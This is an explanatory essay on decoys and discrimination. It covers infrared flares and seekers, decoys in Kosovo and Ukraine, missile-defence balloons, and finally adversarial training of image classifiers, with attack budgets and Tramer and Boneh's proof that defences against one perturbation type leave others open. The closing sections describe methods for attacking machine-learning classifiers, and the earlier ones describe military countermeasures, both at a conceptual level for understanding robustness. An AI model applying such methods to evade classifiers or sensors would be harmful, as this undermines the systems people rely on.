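The Soviet Igla, a shoulder-fired missile that entered service in 1983, used two infrared bands. Flare makers responded by changing the spectrum of their flares. A cooler flare would have the right ratio between the two bands, but it would need as much glowing area as the engine. At 4.5 micrometres, a 2,200 K flare needs only a tenth of that area. Some makers instead chose fuels that produce a lot of hot carbon dioxide, which adds radiation in the longer band. Others used materials that ignite on contact with air and can burn with a flame several metres long.

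### Movement, shape and lasers

A flare that matches an aircraft in two infrared bands still differs from it in other ways that a sensor can measure. Later versions of the American Stinger also measure ultraviolet light, in which a flare looks different from an engine burning jet fuel. Other seekers record the target's position from one scan to the next and can reject a source that suddenly falls behind, because a flare slows sharply after release while the aircraft flies on. Aircrews can counter this by releasing a continuous stream of flares, so that one is always close to the aircraft, or by towing a decoy.

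An imaging seeker, now standard on Western short-range air-to-air missiles, uses an array of detectors to form a heat picture. It can reject a source of the wrong size or shape even if the colour is right. Some aircrews now drop flares before anyone has fired, so that the seeker never gets a clear initial picture of the aircraft.

Infrared jammers have gone through a similar sequence. An early type, which the US fitted to helicopters, surrounded a heated block with spinning lenses that sent out flashes of heat. A reticle seeker determines direction from the timing of pulses, so false pulses at a similar rate steer it the wrong way. An imaging seeker doesn't depend on that timing, so the hot block may only make the helicopter easier to find.

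*Directed infrared countermeasures* aim a beam, now usually a laser, at the approaching missile. A beam two degrees across is about 13,000 times as intense as the same power spread in all directions. That can be enough to dazzle the detector itself, so the laser can work against an imaging seeker as well as one that uses a reticle. The laser must emit at a wavelength that the seeker's filters let through, and it depends on a separate sensor to detect the launch and direct the beam. It has no effect on a missile that has no heat sensor in its nose and instead follows a guidance beam from the launcher using a receiver in its tail.

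### Removing a signal and reproducing one

Flares and minesweeping gear reproduce a target's signal. They work when the sensor uses only the quantities they reproduce, and fail when it also requires another, such as colour in a heat seeker or sound in a combined magnetic-acoustic mine. Degaussing a ship and shielding a hot exhaust remove a signal. These measures fail when the sensor can detect the target without that signal. An acoustic mine needs no magnetic field, and a more sensitive seeker can track an aircraft's warm skin from the front, where the exhaust is already hidden. But if the sensor requires a second signal as well as the first, removing the first still protects the target, to the extent that the removal is complete.

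Each extra requirement that helps a weapon resist decoys also gives it another way to miss a real target. A pressure mine does not respond to slow ships, and a seeker that rejects sources with unusual motion may also reject an aircraft in a hard turn.

### How often flares work

Armed forces keep secret how often a particular flare or jammer defeats a particular missile, because an enemy could use the figure to improve its own missiles or defences. Most published figures measure something else, such as how often a missile hits its target. Two early models of the Sidewinder hit with 14 and 19 per cent of shots in Vietnam, and a later model hit with 82 per cent in the Falklands War of 1982. The later missile had a better sensor, but the pilots, tactics and targets were different too. None of these figures compares aircraft that released flares with aircraft that did not. A success rate of 79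 per cent has been reported for Stinger missiles against Soviet helicopters in Afghanistan, but even the number of hits is disputed.

Seekers are also tuned to reject the flares their makers tested. American testers reportedly found that one model of Sidewinder ignored American flares but followed Soviet ones, which differed in burn time, brightness and spacing. On 18 June 2017 a US Navy pilot fired an AIM-9X, a Sidewinder with an imaging seeker, at a Syrian Su-22 attack aircraft, and it missed. Some commentators have suggested that the missile's designers had again relied on American flares, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. The pilot then destroyed the aircraft with a radar-guided missile, which flares do not affect.

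## Decoys and the sensors that tell them from real targets

A flare has to fool one missile for a few seconds, but an inflatable tank may stand in a field for days while drones, radars and satellites observe it, and any of them may measure a property its makers didn't reproduce. Engineers use the term *discrimination* for using sensor measurements to tell real objects from decoys. Attackers and defenders both use decoys. Russia mixes unarmed drones with armed ones, and Yugoslav troops put out wooden tanks for NATO to bomb. Here "the observer" means whichever side has to tell real objects from decoys.

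### How much a measurement tells the observer

A measurement helps only if real objects and decoys produce it at different rates. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two:

LR = P(measurement | real object) / P(measurement | decoy)

The vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 tells the observer nothing, and a ratio of 10 means that the measurement is ten times as probable from a real object as from a decoy. To use it, the observer multiplies the earlier odds that the object is real by the ratio:

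odds after = odds before × LR

Odds convert to a probability by dividing them by themselves plus one, so odds of 4 (four to one) are a probability of 4/5.

In an invented example, 100 objects approach and half are decoys with a perfect radar match. Every radar reading has a ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1 and the probability stays at one half, however powerful the radar. The observer then adds a heat sensor. Its reading fits 90 per cent of real objects and 20 per cent of decoys, so for an object that fits,

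LR = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the probability is 4.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.82.

The decoys' makers respond with a heat source that makes the reading fit 80 per cent of the time. Now

LR = 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the probability is 1.125 / 2.125 ≈ 0.53.

| | Real objects that fit | Decoys that fit | Chance that a fitting object is real | Chance that a non-fitting object is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | (none) |
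| Heat sensor added | 45 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Decoys gain a heat source | 45 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

An observer who fires only at objects that fit the expected signature lets five real targets through in each of the last two rows. This policy saves 45 shots before the heat source is added and 15 afterwards.

The calculation also depends on knowing how often decoys fit. Until someone examines a heated decoy, the observer will keep using 4.5 and be 82 per cent confident in the reading when the true figure is 53 per cent. U-boat crews made a similar mistake with a warning receiver that worked but no longer covered the radar used to hunt them.

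### What another sensor costs the decoy's maker

A decoy's price divided by its chance of passing inspection gives its maker's cost for each shot it draws. Suppose a decoy costs $10,000 and the heat source adds $5,000:

| | Price | Chance of passing | Cost per shot drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Heat sensor added | $10,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 |
| Decoy gains a heat source | $15,000 | 0.8 | $18,750 |

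The heat source is worth fitting, and would be at any price that kept the decoy under $40,000. But the maker still pays nearly twice as much per wasted shot as before the observer had a heat sensor. A third sensor would start the same process again. Adding one feature can also require other changes, because a heater needs fuel or a battery, and the added weight may need a larger airframe and engine. Eventually the decoy costs so much that its maker would do better to buy another weapon. The observer has to pay for the sensor, but can use one sensor to examine many decoys, while the maker has to improve every decoy.

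The observer doesn't always need to discriminate, however. Suppose each real object would do $2 million of damage, every shot hits, and an interceptor costs $500,000. Firing is worthwhile if the chance that the object is real exceeds

$500,000 / $2,000,000 = 0.25.

With the heat sensor, the observer should therefore ignore objects that don't fit, since only 11 per cent of them are real. Once the decoys are warm, that figure rises to 33 per cent and the observer should fire at everything, so the heat sensor no longer changes any decision. If an interceptor costs $2,500, the threshold for firing is about 0.1 per cent, so the observer should fire at everything whether or not the decoys are warm, as long as there are enough interceptors.

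### Kosovo, 1999

NATO pilots over Kosovo were close to that last situation. In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days because of its campaign against Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Haun, who flew 28 missions in an A-10 attack aircraft, describes the air war in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019). He saw more decoys as the war went on. Air defences kept the pilots above 10,000 feet, where they struggled to tell decoys from valid targets, so they generally struck whatever they found. Haun argues that this was sensible because targets were rare and bombs plentiful. If a target disappeared when a bomb hit it, it had probably been a decoy.

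The figures on weapons support him. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine defending Newsweek's account of the war says NATO used 956 munitions against the tanks its pilots claimed, and that 916 of them were unguided bombs. But according to the magazine's *True Blue* (2000), NATO had too few aircraft to operate over Kosovo for more than a few hours a day, so a decoy may have hurt it more by using up flying time than by using up bombs.

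Nobody has settled how much real equipment the pilots hit. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, and *True Blue* give these rival counts:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

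The counts differ partly because they measure different things. NATO's September figures cover strikes that analysts confirmed from the pilot's report and at least one other source, such as cockpit video or a reconnaissance photograph. Newsweek took its figures from a draft by the team that examined the ground that July. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), a rebuttal, says that this team recorded only what remained and found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. NATO's count of 93 therefore includes 26 wrecks and 67 vehicles that nobody found.

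Sources disagree on whether the Yugoslavs took those 67 away. *True Blue* says they used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks. Its author, Rebecca Grant, had consulted for the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. *Disjointed War* says the Yugoslavs had few such vehicles and that the ground team found no drag marks. It also cites arms-control declarations in which Yugoslavia reported only nine fewer tanks after the war than before. But NATO's team had found 14 wrecked tanks, so either the army had replaced some or the declaration was wrong. The declarations also would not count repaired tanks as losses. Witnesses told Haun in 2010 that the Serbs or NATO-led peacekeepers had towed some damaged vehicles away from one of his targets. This suggests that some removal happened, but it doesn't show how often.

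The number of decoys is just as uncertain. The Independent reported that NATO accepted 93 of its pilots' 181 claims against tanks and self-propelled guns. It classed 19 of the others as duplicates and nine as decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. If none of those 60 was a decoy, decoys made up 5 per cent of the claims, and if all of them were, 38 per cent. Even the upper figure could be too low, because some of the evidence used to confirm hits had the same limitation as the pilot's view. Cockpit video shows the same outline from the same height, so its likelihood ratio for a tank against a good wooden copy may be close to 1. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that July that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wood draped with plastic sheeting, which would be consistent with a share well above 5 per cent, though "many" is too vague to give a figure.

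Accounts of other Yugoslav methods are harder to check because they come from an unnamed military official in Belgrade, who spoke to Fisk (1999) for *Liberation Of Kosovo*. The official said that crews fired their missiles and then replaced the batteries with mock-ups. Crews moved every 12 hours because NATO needed at least that long to identify the firing point and return. The mock-ups didn't have to be very convincing, because a real battery had just fired from that spot and pilots already had good reason to expect one there. The official also said that technicians examined an unexploded Tomahawk cruise missile and concluded that it partly followed heat, so reservists burned tyres beside bridges. The fires could only have worked if the technicians were right about the sensor.

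Consistent signs can mislead an observer even when nobody has planted them. On 12 May Haun bombed a long metal barn because heavy vehicles had left tracks leading to it, the earth banks beside it looked like tank positions, and intelligence had placed tanks in the village. Eleven years later the family who owned it told him that the tanks had left the day before the bombing. The barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. All three signs were evidence that tanks had been there, but he couldn't use any of them to distinguish an occupied barn from one that the tanks had just left, so having all three was little more informative than having one.

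Decoys were probably a minor reason NATO did so little damage to the army in Kosovo. *Disjointed War* puts more weight on troops who dispersed and hid under trees and in villages, on strict rules about identifying targets, and on the weather, which was good overall on only 21 of the 78 days.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed drones into Ukraine alongside its armed Shahed and Geran drones. War on the Rocks describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a layered sphere that reflects radar waves back towards their source. This makes a small drone's echo much stronger, and close enough to a Shahed's that air defenders treat the decoy as a threat. The article cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys.

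The author puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who destroys a $10,000 decoy with a $500,000 interceptor spends 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, including the Sting, a $2,500 drone. If it takes three Stings to bring down one decoy, the defender spends $7,500, which is less than the price of a decoy near the top of the range but more than that of a $5,000 one.

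Cheap interceptors reduce the need to tell decoys from armed drones, but they don't remove it. A crew chasing a decoy can't chase an armed drone at the same time, and interceptors can run out during a large attack. Ukraine has also used its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to try to exhaust Russian air defences.

Radar can measure more than the strength of an echo, and BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes what else the American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy has to imitate to pass for a fighter. The decoy receives the radar's pulse, splits and delays it so that the reply seems to come from a longer object, and adds the flicker that a jet engine's spinning blades give to an echo. It also varies the strength and polarisation of the reply, because the most reflective point on a large aircraft shifts as the aircraft turns. All of these features imitate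 a fighter's radar echo, and none affects what a heat sensor would measure.

The founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, wrote the War on the Rocks article, so he has an interest in the subject. In January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that his side was due to occupy the next day. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check the trench, from which the Ukrainians learned that the Russians already held it. The call fooled people, but he acknowledges that a similar effect of decoys on automated classifiers is his proposal and that no one has observed it, because outsiders can't see the classifiers' decisions. He also expects any advantage to be short-lived, since a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to label it.

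### Inflatable equipment

A ground decoy often has to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. In *To Survive, Deceive*, the French army officer Hémez (2021) says a good dummy tank should reproduce the real one's radar, heat and radio signatures as well as its appearance. He prices such a decoy at €30,000 to €150,000, compared with an estimated €15.9 million for a French Leclerc tank.

In November 2026, El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* summarised an investigation by The Telegraph into cheap Chinese decoys. A company called Gauss advertises inflatable aircraft, armoured vehicles and missile launchers, and some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The company claims in its sales material that certain models imitate heat and radio-frequency signatures, and that some shelters give off heat as if they held equipment. No independent measurements support these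 claims, and the lowest prices may not apply to the models with added signatures.

It is unclear how many Chinese-made inflatable decoys Russia has bought. According to TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*, The Telegraph found at least $121.8 million of Russian imports from China under a customs code that covers inflatable decoys. The same code covers camping and sports goods, so we can infer almost nothing about military purchases from the total. Earlier documentation shows at least some Chinese-made decoys in Russian service.

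A few reports describe decoys drawing expensive weapons. In August 2024 Russian forces said they had destroyed a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher in the Sumy region with an Iskander-M ballistic missile, which Kyiv Post prices at $3 million. A Prague-based blogger said the missile had hit an inflatable copy made by the Czech company Inflatech. If he was right, a real launcher had made the copy more convincing. The Russians had watched an M270 fire and drive off, then lost track of it, so they had reason to expect a launcher when a drone found something similar among trees. TechRadar describes a case involving a cheaper weapon, in which a Russian loitering munition reportedly struck an apparent F-16 at Kanatove airfield. Analysts later identified the aircraft as a dummy.

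Such cases show that decoys sometimes work. They don't show how often, because drone crews seldom publish video of the decoys they recognise and ignore. A fair estimate of the success rate would have to count those decoys too.

Simulations can supply that missing number, but only by assuming how an enemy behaves. Hémez describes a US Army study from the late 1980s that used a computer program called Janus to simulate a battle between 28 American tanks and a Soviet tank regiment. With decoys, the American side lost 18.3 per cent fewer tanks and destroyed 4.5 per cent more of the enemy's. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, a US Army thesis that also used Janus, concluded that decoys help when commanders build them into their plan of manoeuvre.

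The study that Hémez describes found that using more than one decoy per tank brought no further benefit, and that using four could do harm. With four decoys per tank, the number of vehicles made the deception more obvious to the enemy, who could then look harder for the real tanks. The extra decoys would help only against an enemy choosing targets at random, who would hit the tank a fifth of the time.

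Cheap attack drones have made it harder for a decoy to waste more of the enemy's money than it costs. War on the Rocks puts high-end inflatable vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000, less than a Javelin anti-tank missile at about $217,000. But Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, puts a mass-produced first-person-view drone at $400, excluding its explosive and any special sensor. At that price, a $10,000 inflatable would have to draw 25 drones to recover its cost. It can still be worth buying if it saves a real vehicle or distracts the enemy at an important moment, but it won't exhaust a stock of drones at a profit. A decoy meant to do that would have to cost well under $400, and the author knows of no documented use of emitters that cheap.

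### Mannequins for machine vision

Also in November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported dummy positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. Photographs showed pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Ukraine had intensified its attacks on supply routes since May, including the highway from Mariupol towards Crimea. Russian bloggers said Ukraine was using Hornet-2 drones, which have machine vision and can pick out targets themselves. UNN thinks the mannequins are probably meant to distract these drones, but says there are no reliable data on whether they do.

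Judging from the photographs, the mannequins copy shape and colour. If a drone has only a daylight camera, its software may detect little difference between a mannequin and a soldier standing still. A thermal camera would probably distinguish them easily on a cold night, unless the Russians heat the mannequins. Movement could also distinguish soldiers from mannequins.

Hémez expects automation to favour decoys, because a realistic dummy can supply every signal an algorithm looks for, without raising the doubt that a person might feel. The retraining described in the War on the Rocks article would reduce that advantage, so a new decoy may benefit only until developers collect enough examples of it to retrain the software. How long that takes depends on how quickly confirmed images of decoys reach them from the front. No published test measures either effect on the drones now in use.

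### Making the real object look like a decoy

So far the maker has tried to raise the lower half of the likelihood ratio, the chance that a decoy produces the right measurement. *Anti-simulation* changes the upper half, by making the real object resemble a decoy or some other thing the observer will ignore. In the invented example, the heat reading fits 90 per cent of real objects and 20 per cent of decoys. Suppose the attacker shields the real objects until only 20 per cent of them fit. The ratio becomes

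0.2 / 0.2 = 1,

and the probability returns to one half, although nobody has improved a single decoy.

Armies have long used tents and paint to disguise real targets. Hémez writes that in Operation Bertram, a British deception in 1942, 722 canopies of wood and canvas made tanks look like three-ton trucks. In Kosovo, Haun saw Serbian troops driving from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack. Fisk reports that Yugoslavia hid MiG-29 fighters among trees and surrounded them with farm machinery and metal sheeting to disguise their signature. Disguising a military vehicle as a civilian one can count as perfidy, a kind of deception that the laws of war restrict.

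Anti-simulation takes little equipment when there are many decoys and few real objects. An attacker with one weapon and 20 decoys would need 20 heaters to make the decoys convincing, but only one shield to make the weapon resemble them. But the disguise may hinder the real object. Serbian troops in cars had no armour or heavy guns, which would have been a serious disadvantage against an army but mattered little against unarmed villagers.

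### Warheads and balloons in space

Decoys are hardest to tell from real targets in long-range missile defence, because a warhead and a balloon released at the same speed and in the same direction follow practically the same path for most of the flight. Gravity accelerates both equally, and above the atmosphere there is no air to slow the lighter balloon.

The air separates them on the way down. An object's deceleration from drag is

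a = ρv²CA / 2m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C the drag coefficient, A the frontal area and m the mass. Suppose two objects have the same size and shape, with CA equal to 3 square metres, and both travel at 7 km/s. One is a 1 kg balloon and the other weighs 1,000 kg. Drag slows the balloon by 10 metres per second every second once the air density reaches about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ kg per cubic metre, roughly 108 km up. The heavy object needs air 1,000 times as dense for the same effect, which it meets at about 66 km. A sensor can now tell them apart, but a warhead descending at 3 km/s reaches the ground about 36 seconds after passing 108 km. An interceptor that waits for this evidence can protect only a small area around its launcher.

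A defence covering a whole country therefore has to intercept in space, before air drag slows the light balloons and exposes them as decoys. Anti-simulation, which disguises the warhead as a decoy, is especially useful to the attacker there. A decoy that imitates a bare warhead has to match its shape, radar echo, temperature and rotation. If the attacker instead puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it among empty ones, the observer sees only balloons. Some differences may remain, because a heavy, warm object inside a balloon affects how it moves and cools. The attacker can put small heaters in the empty balloons, or make every balloon different so that the one with the warhead does not stand out.

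In April 2000 eleven physicists and engineers applied this kind of analysis to the United States' planned national missile defence. In their report, *Countermeasures* (not the naval textbook chapter of the same title), they assessed three countermeasures that they considered available to any country able to deploy a long-range missile, and concluded that the planned system would be ineffective against even a limited attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which organised the study with a security programme at MIT, says that an attacker's countermeasures would matter more than the number of missiles.

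Much depends on that judgement about what an attacker could build. In the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, a panel member explains that the panel assumed a country's skill at countermeasures would match its skill at missiles. He argues that planners have to consider what a country is capable of, because it can develop countermeasures without anyone observing it. US intelligence analysts had also judged in a 1999 estimate that countermeasures would be available to emerging missile states. One critic objected that the panel's premise set no upper limit on the attacker's technical ability, because it assumed that anyone who could build the missile could also easily design, test and deploy the countermeasures. The Pentagon had set itself the narrower task of defending against a limited attack with unsophisticated countermeasures.

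The objection has some merit. Inflating a balloon around a warhead in space and releasing it cleanly takes different skills from building a rocket, and a country that tests the procedure in flight may show the defender what to look for. It also can't easily find out how its decoys appear to American sensors. This matters less with anti-simulation, because the balloons only have to look like each other, not like a warhead, and the attacker can compare them on the ground. The report is an engineering analysis of a system that didn't yet exist, so it is better evidence of what physics allows an attacker to attempt than of how often a given country would succeed.

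When a city is at stake, it is worth firing even at an object with a 5 per cent chance of being the warhead, so the defender is limited by the number of interceptors rather than their price. Suppose the defender has 40 interceptors and assigns two to each object. One missile carrying a warhead and 19 indistinguishable balloons would use up all 40. If a sensor could rule out 15 of the balloons and never misclassified the warhead, ten interceptors would be enough. If it misclassified the warhead as a balloon one time in ten, the defender would still save 30 interceptors but would lose the city in at least a tenth of such attacks.

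## Why a classifier trained against one kind of adversarial input stays open to others

Developers who train an image classifier on altered pictures alter them only in certain permitted ways, and this set of permitted changes corresponds to the channel.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard formula for adversarial training:

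min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. E means the average over inputs, and S is the set of permitted changes δ.

The inner part of the formula is an attack that finds, for each picture, the permitted change that raises the loss most. Developers can't try every change in S, so they usually approximate the worst one by projected gradient descent. A program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and alters the picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change falls outside S, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted change. After some tens of these steps, the program carries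 out the outer part of the formula by adjusting θ to lower the loss on the altered picture.

If the loss is low for every change in S, the set of changes allowed in training, no attack from S will succeed. But the formula contains no term for changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change, and left broader definitions of image similarity to later research.

### What the permitted sets contain

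Researchers mostly use four sets. In the first three, ε is the attacker's budget and δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value.

- L∞ ("L-infinity"): max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε.
- L1: Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The changes may add up to at most ε, whether they are spread thinly or fall on a few pixels.
- L2: √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε. The altered picture lies within a straight-line distance ε of the original, if each pixel value is a coordinate.
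- Rotations and translations: the whole picture may turn or shift within stated limits, such as 30 degrees and 3 pixels.

A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every number by about 0.016, for a total change of 48. An L1 budget of 7.8 rules that out because it limits the total change, but it lets the attacker change seven numbers from 0 to 1, each by 64 times the L∞ limit. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so training against one leaves some attacks under the other uncovered.

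Shifting a picture by one pixel can exceed both budgets, because pixel values change sharply wherever the picture has an edge, yet a person would hardly notice the shift. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that the best image classifiers of the time were vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model that holds up when an attacker replaces individual tokens (words or parts of words) can still fail when the attacker paraphrases the sentence or alters single characters.

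### An example in which no classifier resists both attacks

Developers could put both sets into S and train on their union. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data this cannot work, however long the training lasts. Their data are artificial. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability, and has one strong feature and d weak ones:

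x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = yη + noise, for i = 1 to d, with η = α/√d

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

If d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, then η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the class only 51 per cent of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 averages +300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

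An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This moves the sum by 600, from an average of +300 to −300, and accuracy drops to about 0.1 per cent. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2, which makes almost no difference. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has the opposite weakness. A shift of 0.06 takes that feature from 1 to 0.94, leaving its sign unchanged, but an L1 change of 2 takes it from 1 to −1.

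| Classifier | No attack | L∞, budget 0.06 | L1, budget 2 | Average over both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Reads the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |

The pattern follows from how each limit on input changes affects a weighted sum. An L∞ limit of ε lets every input change by up to ε, so the sum can move by at most ε times the total of the absolute weights. An L1 limit of ε caps the combined size of the changes, so the sum can move by at most ε times the largest absolute weight. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that rely on many weak features, where an L∞ change can shift each feature slightly but all in the harmful direction.

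Theorem 1 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper shows that a classifier cannot resist both attacks by using both kinds of feature. For L∞ changes of size 2η and L1 changes of size 2, every classifier has an average error of at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair *mutually exclusive perturbations*.

The proof is short. Start with an input of class +1, whose strong feature is usually +1 and whose weak features average +0.03. The L∞ attacker shifts the weak features so that they average −0.03. Now start with an input of class −1. The L1 attacker reverses its strong feature, which is then usually +1, while its weak features still average −0.03. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution but belong to different classes. In the terms used for decoys, the likelihood ratio is 1. Every time the classifier answers +1 to such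 an input, it is right if the first attacker made it and wrong if the second did. The same holds with the signs reversed, so

accuracy under the L∞ attack + accuracy under the L1 attack = 1.

One half is an upper bound on the average accuracy, because these are only two of the possible attacks and an attacker could lower it further with better ones within the same budgets.

Running two specialised classifiers side by side doesn't solve the problem. When they disagree, the defender has to work out which one the attacker has fooled, and here the input contains no information about that.

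### How much depends on the budgets

The result holds for this distribution and these budgets, but a small enough budget for either attack would remove the conflict. If the L∞ budget in the example were 0.015 instead of 0.06, the average sum would fall only from 300 to 150. The classifier that adds the weak features would still be 93 per cent accurate under that attack and 99.9 per cent accurate under the L1 attack. If the L1 budget were 0.9 instead of 2, the attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and the classifier that uses it would remain 95 per cent accurate under both attacks.

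Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that a conflict between resisting one attack and resisting another can come from the data rather than from a fault in training. The proof uses a distribution that they say is much simpler than real data. They hypothesise that current models learn superficial statistics with some of the same properties, but experiments are needed to show whether natural images create the same conflict.

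### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes paired with rotations and translations. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around +1 or −1. Moving the grid hardly affects the weak features, because they all have the same distribution, but it moves the strong feature from its usual place to one of N others. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

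A classifier can resist this by ignoring all 49 places and adding up the remaining weak features, which leaves it vulnerable to the L∞ attack. A classifier that reads the usual place resists the L∞ attack and fails when the picture moves. No classifier can reliably find the strong feature after the move, because the noise gives many weak features values near +1 or −1 as well. It does leave a faint trace among the 49, so the two attacks are only nearly exclusive. The average error is at least

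1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows.

For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error rate below 10 per cent under the L∞ attack, and a different one does under the moves. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5 per cent across the two attacks.

### Combining two changes in one input

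So far the attacker has used one type of change on each input. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who combines two types on the same input, using a share β of the budget for one type and 1 − β of the budget for the other.

An attacker gains nothing by mixing L∞ and L1 changes, over using the stronger one alone, against a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the full L∞ budget lowers the score by 10 and the full L1 budget lowers it by 6, half of each lowers it by 8, and no mixture lowers it by more than 10.

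Rotations and translations don't scale in this way, because a small move may do as much damage as a large one. Suppose the correct class leads by a score of 1.1. Using the full L∞ budget would reduce the lead by 1, and so would moving the strong feature to the worst place for the classifier. Either attack alone fails, because it leaves a lead of 0.1. But if the worst place is also the nearest, the move uses only 2/49 of its budget. The attacker can then use 47/49 of the L∞ budget as well, which reduces the lead by another 0.96. The lead falls to −0.86, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

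An attacker can gain by combining even L∞ and L1 changes if the classifier isn't a weighted sum. In another setting of the same model, with larger L1 and smaller L∞ budgets, Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that errs at most 35 per cent of the time when the attacker has to choose one type. An attacker who uses two thirds of the L∞ budget and one third of the L1 budget can set the strong feature to zero and cancel the average difference in the weak ones. The input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Testing a classifier against each attack separately therefore doesn't show that it will resist both at once.

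### Experiments on photographs and digits

Tramèr and Boneh tested these ideas in 2019 on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained some models against one type of attack and others against several. In their "max" method, the program tries every type of attack on each training picture and trains on the one that raises the loss most. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

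| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | L∞ | L1 | Attacker picks the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both ("max") | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

An evaluator who tested the L∞ model only against L∞ attacks would report 71 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who switched to L1 would reduce that to 16 per cent. Training against one of these attacks still gave some protection against the other, especially training against L1, which raised accuracy under L∞ attacks from zero to 53 per cent. A model can therefore have some robustness to both attacks on these photographs at these budgets. Switching between L∞ attacks and rotations and translations was a clearer case of changing channel, because training against one gave little or no protection against the other. L∞ training left accuracy under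 rotations and translations at about 9 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a model without adversarial training, and the model trained on rotations and translations scored zero under L∞ attacks.

Without any conflict, the jointly trained model could have reached 66.2 per cent in the last column, the lower of the two specialised models' scores. It scored 5 points less. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained to resist several types usually had 5 to 10 points more error than the specialised models.

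A classifier trained jointly against two attacks did worse on average than two specialists, each trained against one of them. The training method may be partly responsible. When a program rotates a CIFAR-10 picture, it fills the empty corners with black, so a simple rule could detect the black pixels and send the picture to the rotation specialist. Such a rule would match the specialists' average performance over the two attacks, although it might not do as well against an attacker who chooses the more damaging of the two.

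The joint models also classified every training picture correctly but did much worse on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised the training pictures. This doesn't prove that a better classifier exists, because a model could also memorise its training data in the artificial example, where two inputs typically lie about 141 units apart and the L∞ attack moves each by only 6.

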